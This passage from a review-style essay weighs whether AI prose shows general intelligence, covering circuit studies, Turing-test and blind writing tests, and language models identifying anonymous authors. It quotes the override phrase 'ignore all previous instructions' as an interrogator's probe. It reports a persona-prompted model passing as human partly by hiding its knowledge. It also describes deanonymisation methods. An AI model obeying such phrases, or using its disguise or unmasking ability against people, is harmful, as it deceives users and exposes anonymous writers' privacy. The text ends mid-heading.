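GPT-2 did worse than chance at reasoning because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Some of the gap with the large models may come from the format, since many questions included instructions, which GPT-2 was not trained to follow. Even so, it would be very hard to predict the difference in reasoning from the small difference in language scores. GPT-2 also lacked the large models' division between kinds of reasoning, which suggests the division depends on being able to do the tasks.

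Kisako and colleagues tested whether such results reflect the wording of the tasks or the abilities they require, and found that the abilities mattered more. Five models used similar circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words. But they used different circuits to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words and to calculate the answer. The circuits for working out the structure of a sentence were also of little use for working out the order of operations in a calculation.

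However, counting shared parts can mislead in both directions. Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with little overlap may still depend on the same few important connections. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found that language models used many of the same neurons for grammar and meaning, but represented each with different patterns of activity across those neurons. In image models, they separated a picture's content from its artistic style in the same way.

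Few of these studies examine writing style itself. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It describes a method that sorted the neurons of a model with 3 billion parameters into groups. The researchers labelled each group using summaries of the texts that activated it most. One of the groups was for writing in general when there were 10 groups, but when there were 20, creative, formal and professional writing had separate groups, and others were for programming. However, a group of neurons can be active during a kind of writing without being necessary for it.

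### When each kind of competence develops

The two kinds of competence also develop at different times. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of the way through. Functional competence, which they measured with tests of world knowledge and of social, physical and common-sense reasoning, kept improving.

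AlKhamissi and colleagues also measured how well activity inside each model predicted activity in the language networks of people reading or hearing the same text. The predictions stopped improving after about 8 billion tokens of training, and their accuracy tracked formal competence more closely than functional competence, which fits the view that the language network mostly handles the form of language. But even untrained models predicted brain activity about half as well as trained ones, so a model's resemblance to the brain is weak evidence of what it has learned.

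Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, deliberately trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did substantially worse overall than similar models that predicted brain activity better, on more than 200 tasks covering grammar, meaning and reasoning. Here again, good average text prediction did not reveal a loss of ability.

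### Objections to the comparison with brains

The brain's division of labour doesn't have to apply to a computer program. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without separate parts could in principle behave like one that has them. The human evidence is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who say that research on the language network relies too heavily on functional MRI, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

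van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, objected that nobody can test a language model's thinking separately from its language. A person with aphasia can show intelligence by composing music, but a model that handles only text has to read every question. Failure may then come from the wording, and success from a verbal shortcut. The later circuit studies partly answer this objection, because researchers can now disable the neurons a model uses for grammar and see whether it still reasons correctly. van Dijk and colleagues also objected to tests that a model can only pass or fail, since thinking ability comes in degrees and people make plenty of mistakes too.

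Many of the functional failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed have since disappeared. The large models in the study by Han and colleagues scored well on all three kinds of reasoning, and today's leading models no longer struggle with the sums that GPT-4 got wrong. The gap between formal and functional competence may therefore have been a stage in development rather than a permanent limit. This is consistent with the view of Mahowald and colleagues that functional competence might be within reach but would probably take more than predicting words, and developers did later train models directly on reasoning problems.

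Abilities that usually occur together can also have separate mechanisms. People use different brain networks for language and reasoning, yet vocabulary is one of the best predictors of their overall test scores. The circuit studies therefore count against the claim that good style requires general intelligence, but not against the claim that the two usually occur together. In the study by Han and colleagues, the models with the clearest division between language and reasoning were good at both. As reasoning becomes more common among fluent models, readers have better grounds to expect it from any new model before reading its prose, though the prose still adds little to that expectation.

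## Blind tests of AI writing

Readers who know that a machine wrote a text, as nostalgebraist did with GPT-2's imitations of Nabokov, may judge it by its source. Blind tests prevent this by hiding who or what wrote each text. Most readers in these tests can't tell short AI texts from human ones, and they often like the AI texts slightly better. But the same model can pass as human or fail depending on the style someone gives it, so the results are better evidence of style than of general intelligence.

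### Passing the Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. They included the 1960s chatbot Eliza to check that interrogators were paying attention.

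Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and usually replies in fewer than five words.

| System | Instructions | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
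| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | With persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | Brief | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% |
| Eliza | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Undergraduate interrogators could ask about life on their own campus, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

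GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities with and without the persona, so its manner must explain why its success rate doubled. GPT-4o did no better than Eliza, although it is far more capable. Some interrogators judged Eliza to be human because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite.

Jones and Bergen also sorted the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts. The most common, at 27%, was linguistic style, such as a typing error. Another 23% were about how the conversation went, such as whether a witness dodged questions. Interrogators cited knowledge and reasoning much less often, and probed them in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50%. They were free to ask harder questions, as Turing's interrogator does, but few did, so passing mostly showed that a witness could make convincing casual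 conversation.

Showing knowledge could make a witness seem less human. One of the reasons judges gave that most often accompanied a correct verdict was that the witness lacked knowledge any AI would have. GPT-4.5's persona included an instruction not to show wide knowledge, so the model passed partly by appearing less knowledgeable than it was.

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. This holds if interrogators judge more than style, but an interrogator who goes by slang and typing errors will pick whichever witness has more of them. The two models did have to stay on topic and answer unexpected remarks for several minutes, which takes more ability than Eliza has. To find out how much more, researchers would have to test a much simpler program that uses the same slang and short replies. More skilful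 interrogators might identify the machine more often. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the witness reacted, or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions".

### Imitating fifty novelists

Blind tests of literary style need good human writers for comparison. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. They earned $75 per excerpt and could take as long as they liked.

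GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new excerpt should contain.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, and trained each copy to produce its author's passages from the descriptions. They excluded from the training set the original passages that the writers' excerpts were meant to emulate.

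The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and picked the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt closer to its style.

| Judges | Question | Chose the AI excerpt after prompting alone | Chose the AI excerpt after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
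| MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | about 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers | Better written | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | about 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For MFA writers judging the style of the fine-tuned excerpts, the ratio was 8.16. It compares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one, so if p is the probability of choosing the AI excerpt,

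odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to a p of 74%, which means the writers chose the AI excerpt nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The paper gives the probabilities for fine-tuning, and they match this formula. The table's figures for prompting come from applying the formula to the other odds ratios.

The most informative result is that the experts went from clearly preferring the human excerpts to preferring the AI ones after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on one novelist's books. This fine-tuning teaches the model how that novelist writes, but there is no reason to think it improves the model's reasoning. The experts seem to have disliked the usual style of chat models. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the experts were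 much less likely to choose an excerpt that Pangram rated as AI-written. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect, and most of the rest is still unexplained.

This is good evidence that a chat model's bad prose can come from its training as an assistant rather than a lack of ability. It also makes good prose weaker evidence of intelligence, because fine-tuning a model on one author and generating text with it cost a median of only $81. But the model, like LLaMA in the ChatGPT imitation study, already had considerable general ability before fine-tuning.

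The prompted excerpts also came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. The difference in authors can't explain much, since fine-tuning improved the AI's results on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 24. But each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the fine-tuning results rest on 30 AI texts. The experts' preference for the quality of these texts was also modest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. And the human writers were imitating another author and following an outline they hadn't written, so their excerpts may not have been their best work.

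### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson of The New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between human and AI passages. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this result in support of their findings. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI passages after being given each human passage and asked to "craft its own version using its own voice".

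| Author of the human passage | Readers who chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 65% |
| Cormac McCarthy | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin | 49% |
| Elizabeth Bishop | 48% |
| Hilary Mantel | 44% |

These figures from the post average 51%. The 54% may be the share of readers who chose the AI in at least three of the five pairs, or it may come from a different date. Either way, the AI's lead depends on the Sagan pair, since readers chose the AI passage 48% of the time in the other four. With 86,000 readers, the quiz measures their opinion of these ten passages very precisely, but five pairs are far too few to compare AI and human writing in general.

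The post's author preferred the human passage every time and tried to explain why. Le Guin's wizard warns that "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is literally true and fits her point that magic has side effects. Claude's version has healers teach that "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere", but the post's author objects that a returning fever isn't a side effect of the cure. A critic made a similar complaint about other AI fiction in New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), quoting "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Constantin had noticed the same problem in GPT-2's samples, where phrases suited the genre but made no sense together. The newer lapses are harder to spot, and careful readers don't always agree on them. The post's author thought Claude's version of the Mantel passage, about a man who writes letters with several meanings, was a string of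 unsupported claims, while one commenter found several layers of meaning in it and called it really good.

### Whether readers prefer the text or the supposed author

The newsletter writer Max Read doubts that such quizzes measure preference at all. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, he argues that people want to prefer human writing, so when they take a quiz about AI, they guess from the style which passage is human and then prefer that one. If they are wrong about AI style, they will appear to prefer AI. He cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people identified the source of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, worse than chance. They apparently sensed a difference between human and AI poems but mistook which was which, perhaps because they took difficult human poems for machine-made nonsense.

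*The human-authorship halo* (2025) helps test this explanation. Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched the named style. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

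| Judges | Chose GPT-4's version with no labels | With correct labels | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The passages were identical in all three conditions, so the labels alone changed people's choices by nearly 14 percentage points. This supports Read's premise that people favour whatever they believe a human wrote. But the people who saw no labels chose GPT-4's version slightly more than half the time. They also saw no mention of AI, so they had no reason to look for signs of it.

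*Bot or not*, a study by researchers at Villanova University, points the same way. Participants read a short story labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by a person or by ChatGPT. According to the abstract, they rated stories higher when they thought a person wrote them, but they still rated the AI stories higher overall. Because the labels named an author, guesses about who wrote each story can't explain the whole preference. The study used only six stories, three human and three AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, so different human stories might have reversed the result.

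Read's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a quiz comparing two passages closely resembles part of chat models' training. These models learn partly from people's choices between two answers, so a model that wins may have learned only what people like at first sight, which is a much narrower skill than general intelligence.

The label swayed people less when they had a rule to check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Only 6 of the 33 people who saw GPT-4's version labeled as human chose it. Language models shown the same label chose it in 23 of 36 cases, and one praised it for leaving out the letter. This is a reason for caution about studies that use a model to judge writing, and it suggests that checking a specific requirement is a better test than asking for an overall impression.

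### Very short stories by fantasy novelists

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has twice asked his readers to compare stories by published authors with stories by ChatGPT. The published authors did better overall in 2023. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025) describes the second round. Lawrence and three other novelists, including Robin Hobb, each wrote a very short story about a demon, and ChatGPT wrote four, of about 350 words each. Around 3,000 people voted on who wrote the first story, and 1,129 rated the last. On average, readers identified three of the eight correctly, got three wrong and were undecided on two. They also gave the AI stories a higher average rating, and their favourite was one of ChatGPT's.

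One reader got all eight right and explained their method in *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart*. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so about four out of 1,129 random guessers would get a perfect score. One perfect score is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Lawrence says his test wasn't rigorous and that AI does best at very short fiction, whereas the authors in his test usually write long series. The blogger at Thing of Things thought seven of the eight stories were weak, and argued in *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* that the test mainly showed how badly people write and read very short fiction. Still, the result troubled Lawrence. He had always felt that a great book would require a human author, and he now wondered whether a machine that wrote one would be intelligent. This is a version of the inference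 from style to intelligence, but a 350-word story about a demon provides much less evidence than a great book would.

### Readers who recognise chat-model prose

People who often use chat models for writing are far better at recognising AI prose than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI wrote articles of under 1,000 words. Four readers who didn't use the models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. They were barely better than chance, yet quite confident. Five readers who often wrote with the models labelled 93% of the AI articles as AI, and only 4% of the human ones.

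A majority vote of these five readers misclassified only one of 300 articles. The vote remained accurate when the researchers had the AI articles paraphrased and when they instructed OpenAI's o1-pro to hide its usual writing habits. Individual readers' accuracy varied more. One reader, who relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing, detected none of the articles o1-pro wrote under that instruction.

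The successful readers looked for words that chat models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely hopeful endings. The others often took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought people make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when people make more. Knowing how chat models write seems to matter more than knowing literature. In *Bot or not*, readers who said they knew a lot about AI were better at telling AI stories from human ones, but readers who said they knew a lot about fiction were not.

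A very intelligent system could still have recognisable writing habits, so recognising an AI's prose doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. It's also unclear whether practised readers could recognise the prose of a model fine-tuned on one author, which Russell and colleagues didn't test. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report in The New Yorker that even accomplished novelists struggled to distinguish such imitations from human writing. Outside experiments, there may be no way to check whether AI wrote a text. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, reports that a journalist thought an opinion essay was obviously AI-written and that Pangram attributed over 70% of it to AI, but the essay's author denies using AI.

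Chat models also tend to keep their own style when they imitate ordinary people. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 writers of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. Each model was given five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. Programs trained to recognise the writers then judged the results. The models came fairly close in news and email, which follow set formats, but did worse in blogs and forums, where they tended to fall back on a generic tone. Giving them more samples helped only a little.

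These judges were programs, which may detect differences that wouldn't matter to a human reader. But the result fits the MFA writers' opinions of prompted excerpts. A few samples in a prompt don't reliably override a chat model's default style, while fine-tuning on an author's complete works usually does. The models' failure to imitate ordinary writers may therefore reflect the method as much as any limit on what they can learn, though most people haven't written enough to fine-tune a model on.

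### Long structure, ideas and truth

A short passage gives a model little chance to contradict itself. FlowingData (2026), a blog about statistics, made this point about the New York Times quiz and guessed that people would still have the advantage in longer pieces. Suppose a model makes a bad mistake in one passage out of 20. It would do well in a blind test of 450-word excerpts, but a novel of 90,000 words has 200 passages of that length, so about ten would contain a bad mistake. A novel can also fail in ways that no excerpt reveals, such as a character who forgets what happened 50 pages earlier. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent on their own, though the researchers expected later models to manage it.

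In most of these experiments, the model also did not have to decide what to say. Chakrabarty and colleagues supplied a detailed outline, Haverals and Martin supplied the story, and Wang and colleagues supplied a summary. For the New York Times quiz, Claude worked from the human passage. Fixing the content is a sensible way to isolate style, but it removes much of the thinking that writing requires. A person who can turn an outline into a fine paragraph in Atwood's style may still be unable to come up with an idea for a novel.

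These judges also didn't have to check whether a text was true, which matters much more for an essay or an explanation than for a story about a demon. A confident style can hide mistakes, as it did from many raters in the study by Gudibande and colleagues. Judges in a blind test of non-fiction could catch such mistakes if they knew the subject and had time to check each claim, or could question the writer.

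## Identifying authors from their prose

Language models can recognise a style as well as write in one. A model can sometimes name or describe the writer of an unsigned text, which some commentators call "truesight". This would seem very clever in a person, but a model might recognise the writer's style, work out who they are from the subject, or have read a great deal of their work. These explanations have different implications for intelligence.

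### Why predicting text rewards guessing the author

An economist and a teenager would finish the same sentence differently, so a model that can tell which of them is writing will predict the next word better. *Truesight*, a post that proposes a benchmark for the ability, argues that models therefore learn to identify authors as a side effect of learning to predict text. In effect, a good predictor averages over the people who might be writing:

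P(next word) = sum over possible writers of P(writer, given the text so far) × P(next word, given that writer and the text so far)

The network's loss will be lower if its predictions match those this calculation would give, even if it doesn't carry out the calculation or store anyone's name. For example, someone who has written "colour" will probably write "favourite" rather than "favorite", and a model that uses this clue can reduce its loss on that word by about 1 bit.

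In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern proposes a way to measure how much this helps. Researchers would make a model assume that the wrong person is writing, then record how much worse its predictions become. His example of a possible result is 0.01 bits per character, slightly less than Janelle's pronoun was worth in her sentence. At that rate, a text of 2,000 characters (about 350 words) still contains 20 bits of evidence for the true author over the wrong one, which is a likelihood ratio of 2^20, or about a million. Many very weak clues can therefore identify someone together, without any step that resembles a detective's deduction.

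### Early reports

*Language Models Model Us* reports that janus showed GPT-4's base model could identify Gwern as the author of a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. Janus gave the model the comment followed by the words "comment by" and checked the probabilities it assigned to what came next. For a comment by the researcher Beth Barnes on the same page, the model gave her name a probability of about 6%.

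Gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments on that website, so his name was a good guess even without reading the text. The model gave him a probability of 2% or 3% even for Barnes's comment. Barnes had no such advantage, but the model gave her about 1,100 times as much probability for her own comment as for Gwern's. The model therefore got a lot of information about both writers from the text, and Gwern's fame also helped considerably in identifying him.

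Another researcher had tested whether GPT-3 could identify who wrote new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. He informally estimated its accuracy at about 10%, after roughly adjusting for tweets that mentioned their author's name or organisation. Random guessing among so many accounts would almost never succeed.

*Language Models Model Us* tested whether a model could describe writers who weren't famous. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 an average of 300 words from essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012, and asked it about each writer. The table's baseline uses only how common each answer was among the users.

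| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 did much better than the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity. It did worse on sexuality, where answering "straight" every time would have been right for 93% of users. It guessed age correctly more often than the baseline, but its stated probabilities were slightly worse.

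People describe themselves in dating profiles, so these guesses can come from content rather than style. One example mentions being an engineer at a medical devices company, from which most readers would infer that the writer went to college. But when the researchers removed profiles containing words that gave away the writer's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. It was 80% on student essays about set topics, which were too recent for GPT-3.5 to have seen in training. The researchers also compared an early GPT-3.5 with a much more capable GPT-4 model and found no clear difference in accuracy. An ability that barely changes between two such different models is a poor measure of general intelligence, but the researchers call that comparison brief and cite a larger study by Staab and colleagues in which bigger models did consistently better.

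### Kelsey Piper's test

The journalist Kelsey Piper runs private tests on each new model from the leading companies. In one test, she asks the model to guess who wrote her unpublished drafts. Claude Opus 4.7 began to guess correctly in April 2026, as she described in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
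|---|---|---|---|
| Political column about a Ukrainian television series, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a school pupil | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

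To rule out leaks from her account, Piper turned off the memory feature and used incognito mode. She got the same result through the API, the interface that programmers use instead of the chat website, and a friend got it on his own computer. These controls matter because a reader who tried to repeat the test found that Claude was choosing names from a list of favourite writers in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

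The range of genres is the most interesting part. Piper says she has never published film reviews, so Claude couldn't have found her by looking for a known reviewer. But the passages contained clues besides style. The application essay is about competitive debating, and Piper acknowledged that Claude might have reasoned from that. The column reads like the work of an American political commentator, which leaves far fewer candidates.

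Claude's explanations to Piper did not show how it had reached its answers. One was that people in the effective altruism movement, which she has written about, famously love the film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they do. She thinks the models detect "imperceptible tics in prose" and make up the reasons afterwards.

### Replications and failures

Other writers soon repeated the test. Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, used the openings of two unpublished novels. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her as saying that Claude needed 1,441 words of the romance and 1,132 of the science fiction to identify her. According to FlowingData, it needed as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom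 Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book. His test is the weakest replication because Claude may have memorized the passage in training.

More surprisingly, Patrick Stevens reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude reliably named him from two paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move. He calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet and thinks he had never written about the subject online. However, his prompt said that Claude had consistently identified him before, which implied that Claude knew of him and that he enjoyed experimenting with it. The prompt alone never produced his name, so the paragraphs must have contributed something. Other people who tried his prompt had very different success rates.

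Claude mostly failed to identify writers who had published less. It couldn't name Piper's friends who had written little online under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group instead. Mills had blogged for over ten years, but *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* reports that Claude still couldn't identify Mills, even from a post that accidentally included the blog's title. Mills argues that Claude recognises a subculture's style and then names its most famous member.

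If Mills is right, Piper's successes are less impressive than they look. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for every thoughtful essay from her circle would correctly identify all of hers. Judging how much a correct answer shows requires knowing how often Claude gives the same name for other people's writing, which none of these informal tests measured.

### Later models

Stevens tried again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, he reports that the model refused far more often and never named him. Some commenters thought Anthropic had trained it to hide the ability, while others thought it had become worse at several things. One blogger found that Opus 4.8 failed on an article that Opus 4.7 could attribute, but succeeded on another.

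Claude Fable 5, a later model, could recall a great deal about little-known writers. Several researchers with a small online presence gave it their names, told it not to search the internet, and found that it could describe their work. It listed 24 of one blogger's posts by their exact titles. This shows memory rather than recognition of style, but a model that can recall so much about little-known writers has many more candidates when identifying an author.

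*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond these anecdotes with a large experiment. The researchers gave each model one text and asked who wrote it, without internet access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The texts were either private or newly published, so the models couldn't have memorised them with their authors' names. The reviews in the first row come from a machine learning conference that had never revealed who wrote them. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and did that part of the study alone, to keep the reviewers' identities from the others.

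| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 conference reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| 398 private reviews by six people | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 120 research papers (any co-author) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
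| 206 stories and novel excerpts | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments (exact username) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The conference reviews had 3,342 different authors, so a model that always named a few famous people would have got very few right. Mills's explanation may account for some of Claude's mistakes, but it can't account for these scores.

The study also shows that a model can seem to lose an ability when researchers access the model through a different tool. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. Opus 4.8's refusals are therefore poor evidence that it had lost the ability, although the choice of tool doesn't explain its wrong guesses as easily.

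### Memory of the author

Fable 5.2 could identify almost none of the writers it was unfamiliar with. Desai and colleagues gave it each reviewer's name without any text and asked it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. It later named the right reviewer for none of the reviews by people it had rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it had rated 3. It also identified the writer for only 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book website Goodreads, but for every story by people with more than 10,000 ratings there. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with quotations. Every model it tested was more accurate for better-known authors, and the link with fame was strongest in the most accurate models.

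Fable 5.2 named about 90% of the Reddit users who were very familiar to it, whether it was set to reason briefly or at length. For slightly familiar users, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 8% to 38%. Desai and colleagues compare this to the way extra reasoning helps models recall obscure facts. For completely unfamiliar users, even the maximum reasoning effort raised accuracy only from zero to about 8%.

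The same memory seems to help models write. Opus 5.5 imitated Reddit users when given only a username and the name of a forum, and then tried to identify whom it had imitated. It named the intended user at least once for 45% of the accounts that were familiar to it and that it had already identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. Models evidently store something about how particular people write, although a human reader might not find the imitations convincing.

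### Style and subject matter

A model that remembers an author could recognise them by their style or by what they write about. Subject matter can work very well without style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model turn people's posts on the forum Hacker News into summaries of their careers, interests and other traits, with names removed. A second program, which could search the web, identified 226 of 338 people from these summaries and misidentified 25. It had to plan searches, compare sources and decide when to give up, which is better evidence of general intelligence than recognising a familiar style.

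Models also make simpler deductions of this kind from the text alone. In *Ask an LLM*, Mark Carrigan gave an earlier Claude model a page of an unpublished draft. The model inferred that the writer was probably a sociologist or social theorist, partly because the page cited the sociologist Margaret Archer and used her terminology.

Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's subject alone reveals about who wrote it. For each of 34 recent papers, they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two people who worked on the topic. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when they gave it the title and abstract, and to 76% when they gave it the full text and asked who had written it. The full text also contains citations and technical arguments, so the last increase can't all be due to style.

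In a more informative experiment, they had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to disguise its style while keeping its meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 to name the author.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

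Style seems to matter a lot for identifying who wrote a review and very little for research papers, whose subject and citations remain after rewriting. These figures are only a rough guide, because a paraphrase may keep some of the style and may also blur the content. The small loss for stories is surprising if Claude recognises novelists mainly by their sentences. Characters, themes and plots may reveal more about who wrote a story than expected, or the rewriting may have changed too little of the style.

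### What simple word counts can do

Scholars could recognise authors from their style long before language models existed. Stylometry, the statistical analysis of style, often relies on how frequently a writer uses common words. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts to attribute 12 disputed *Federalist Papers*, essays supporting the US Constitution, to James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton.

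One of the most useful words was "upon". Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. Suppose Madison's rate was 0.2 per thousand. An essay of 2,000 words would then contain, on average, six uses if Hamilton wrote it and 0.4 if Madison did. If the word occurred at random, the chance of finding none would be e^−6, or about 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^−0.4, or about 67%, for Madison. Its absence would favour Madison by a likelihood ratio of about 270. Real writers use words in clusters, so the true ratio is smaller, but counts of several such words together give strong evidence.

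The method also works on less literary texts. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) applied it to texts including formal legal reports and short social media posts, and recovered basic groupings by style in both short and long texts. Desai and colleagues compared AI models' prose with a similar method, using the frequencies of 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest in style to another model from the same company. Opus 5.5 can also name the company behind 98% of texts from those three families, but this looks like much weaker evidence of intelligence because word counts can separate the families too.

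Stylometry usually needs long samples from a short list of candidate authors, as did the small GPT-2 networks that were each trained on one novelist. Opus 4.7 was given neither when it identified Piper, but its advantage may have been mostly an enormous memory, which in effect supplied both the samples and the list.

### What rival models' failures suggest

ChatGPT and Gemini were close to Claude in general ability in April 2026, but neither identified Piper as the author of her column. Opus 4.6, the previous version of Claude, had attributed her film review to someone else a week earlier. If identifying authors depended mainly on general intelligence, models this similar should have done about equally well.

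Five passages by one writer are weak evidence, and ChatGPT did get two of them right. Another blogger found that the latest ChatGPT and Gemini models could both name him from three short texts, just as Claude could. The larger study provides stronger evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 each distinguished human prose from AI prose with 93% accuracy on a sample of 860 documents. But Opus 5.5 identified the writer of more than four times as many private reviews, while Sol did slightly better on stories. Differences in what the companies trained them on would explain this pattern more easily than a difference in intelligence.

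Naming an author correctly mostly shows that the model has read them. Failing to name one is also weak evidence of low intelligence, since even an intelligent person can't name a writer they have never heard of. Having read the author explains less when a model recognises a journalist from a fantasy novel she wrote, because it has to separate her habits from the genre. Counting words can sometimes do this too, since people use words such as "upon" in any kind of writing.

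### A test that would separate the explanations

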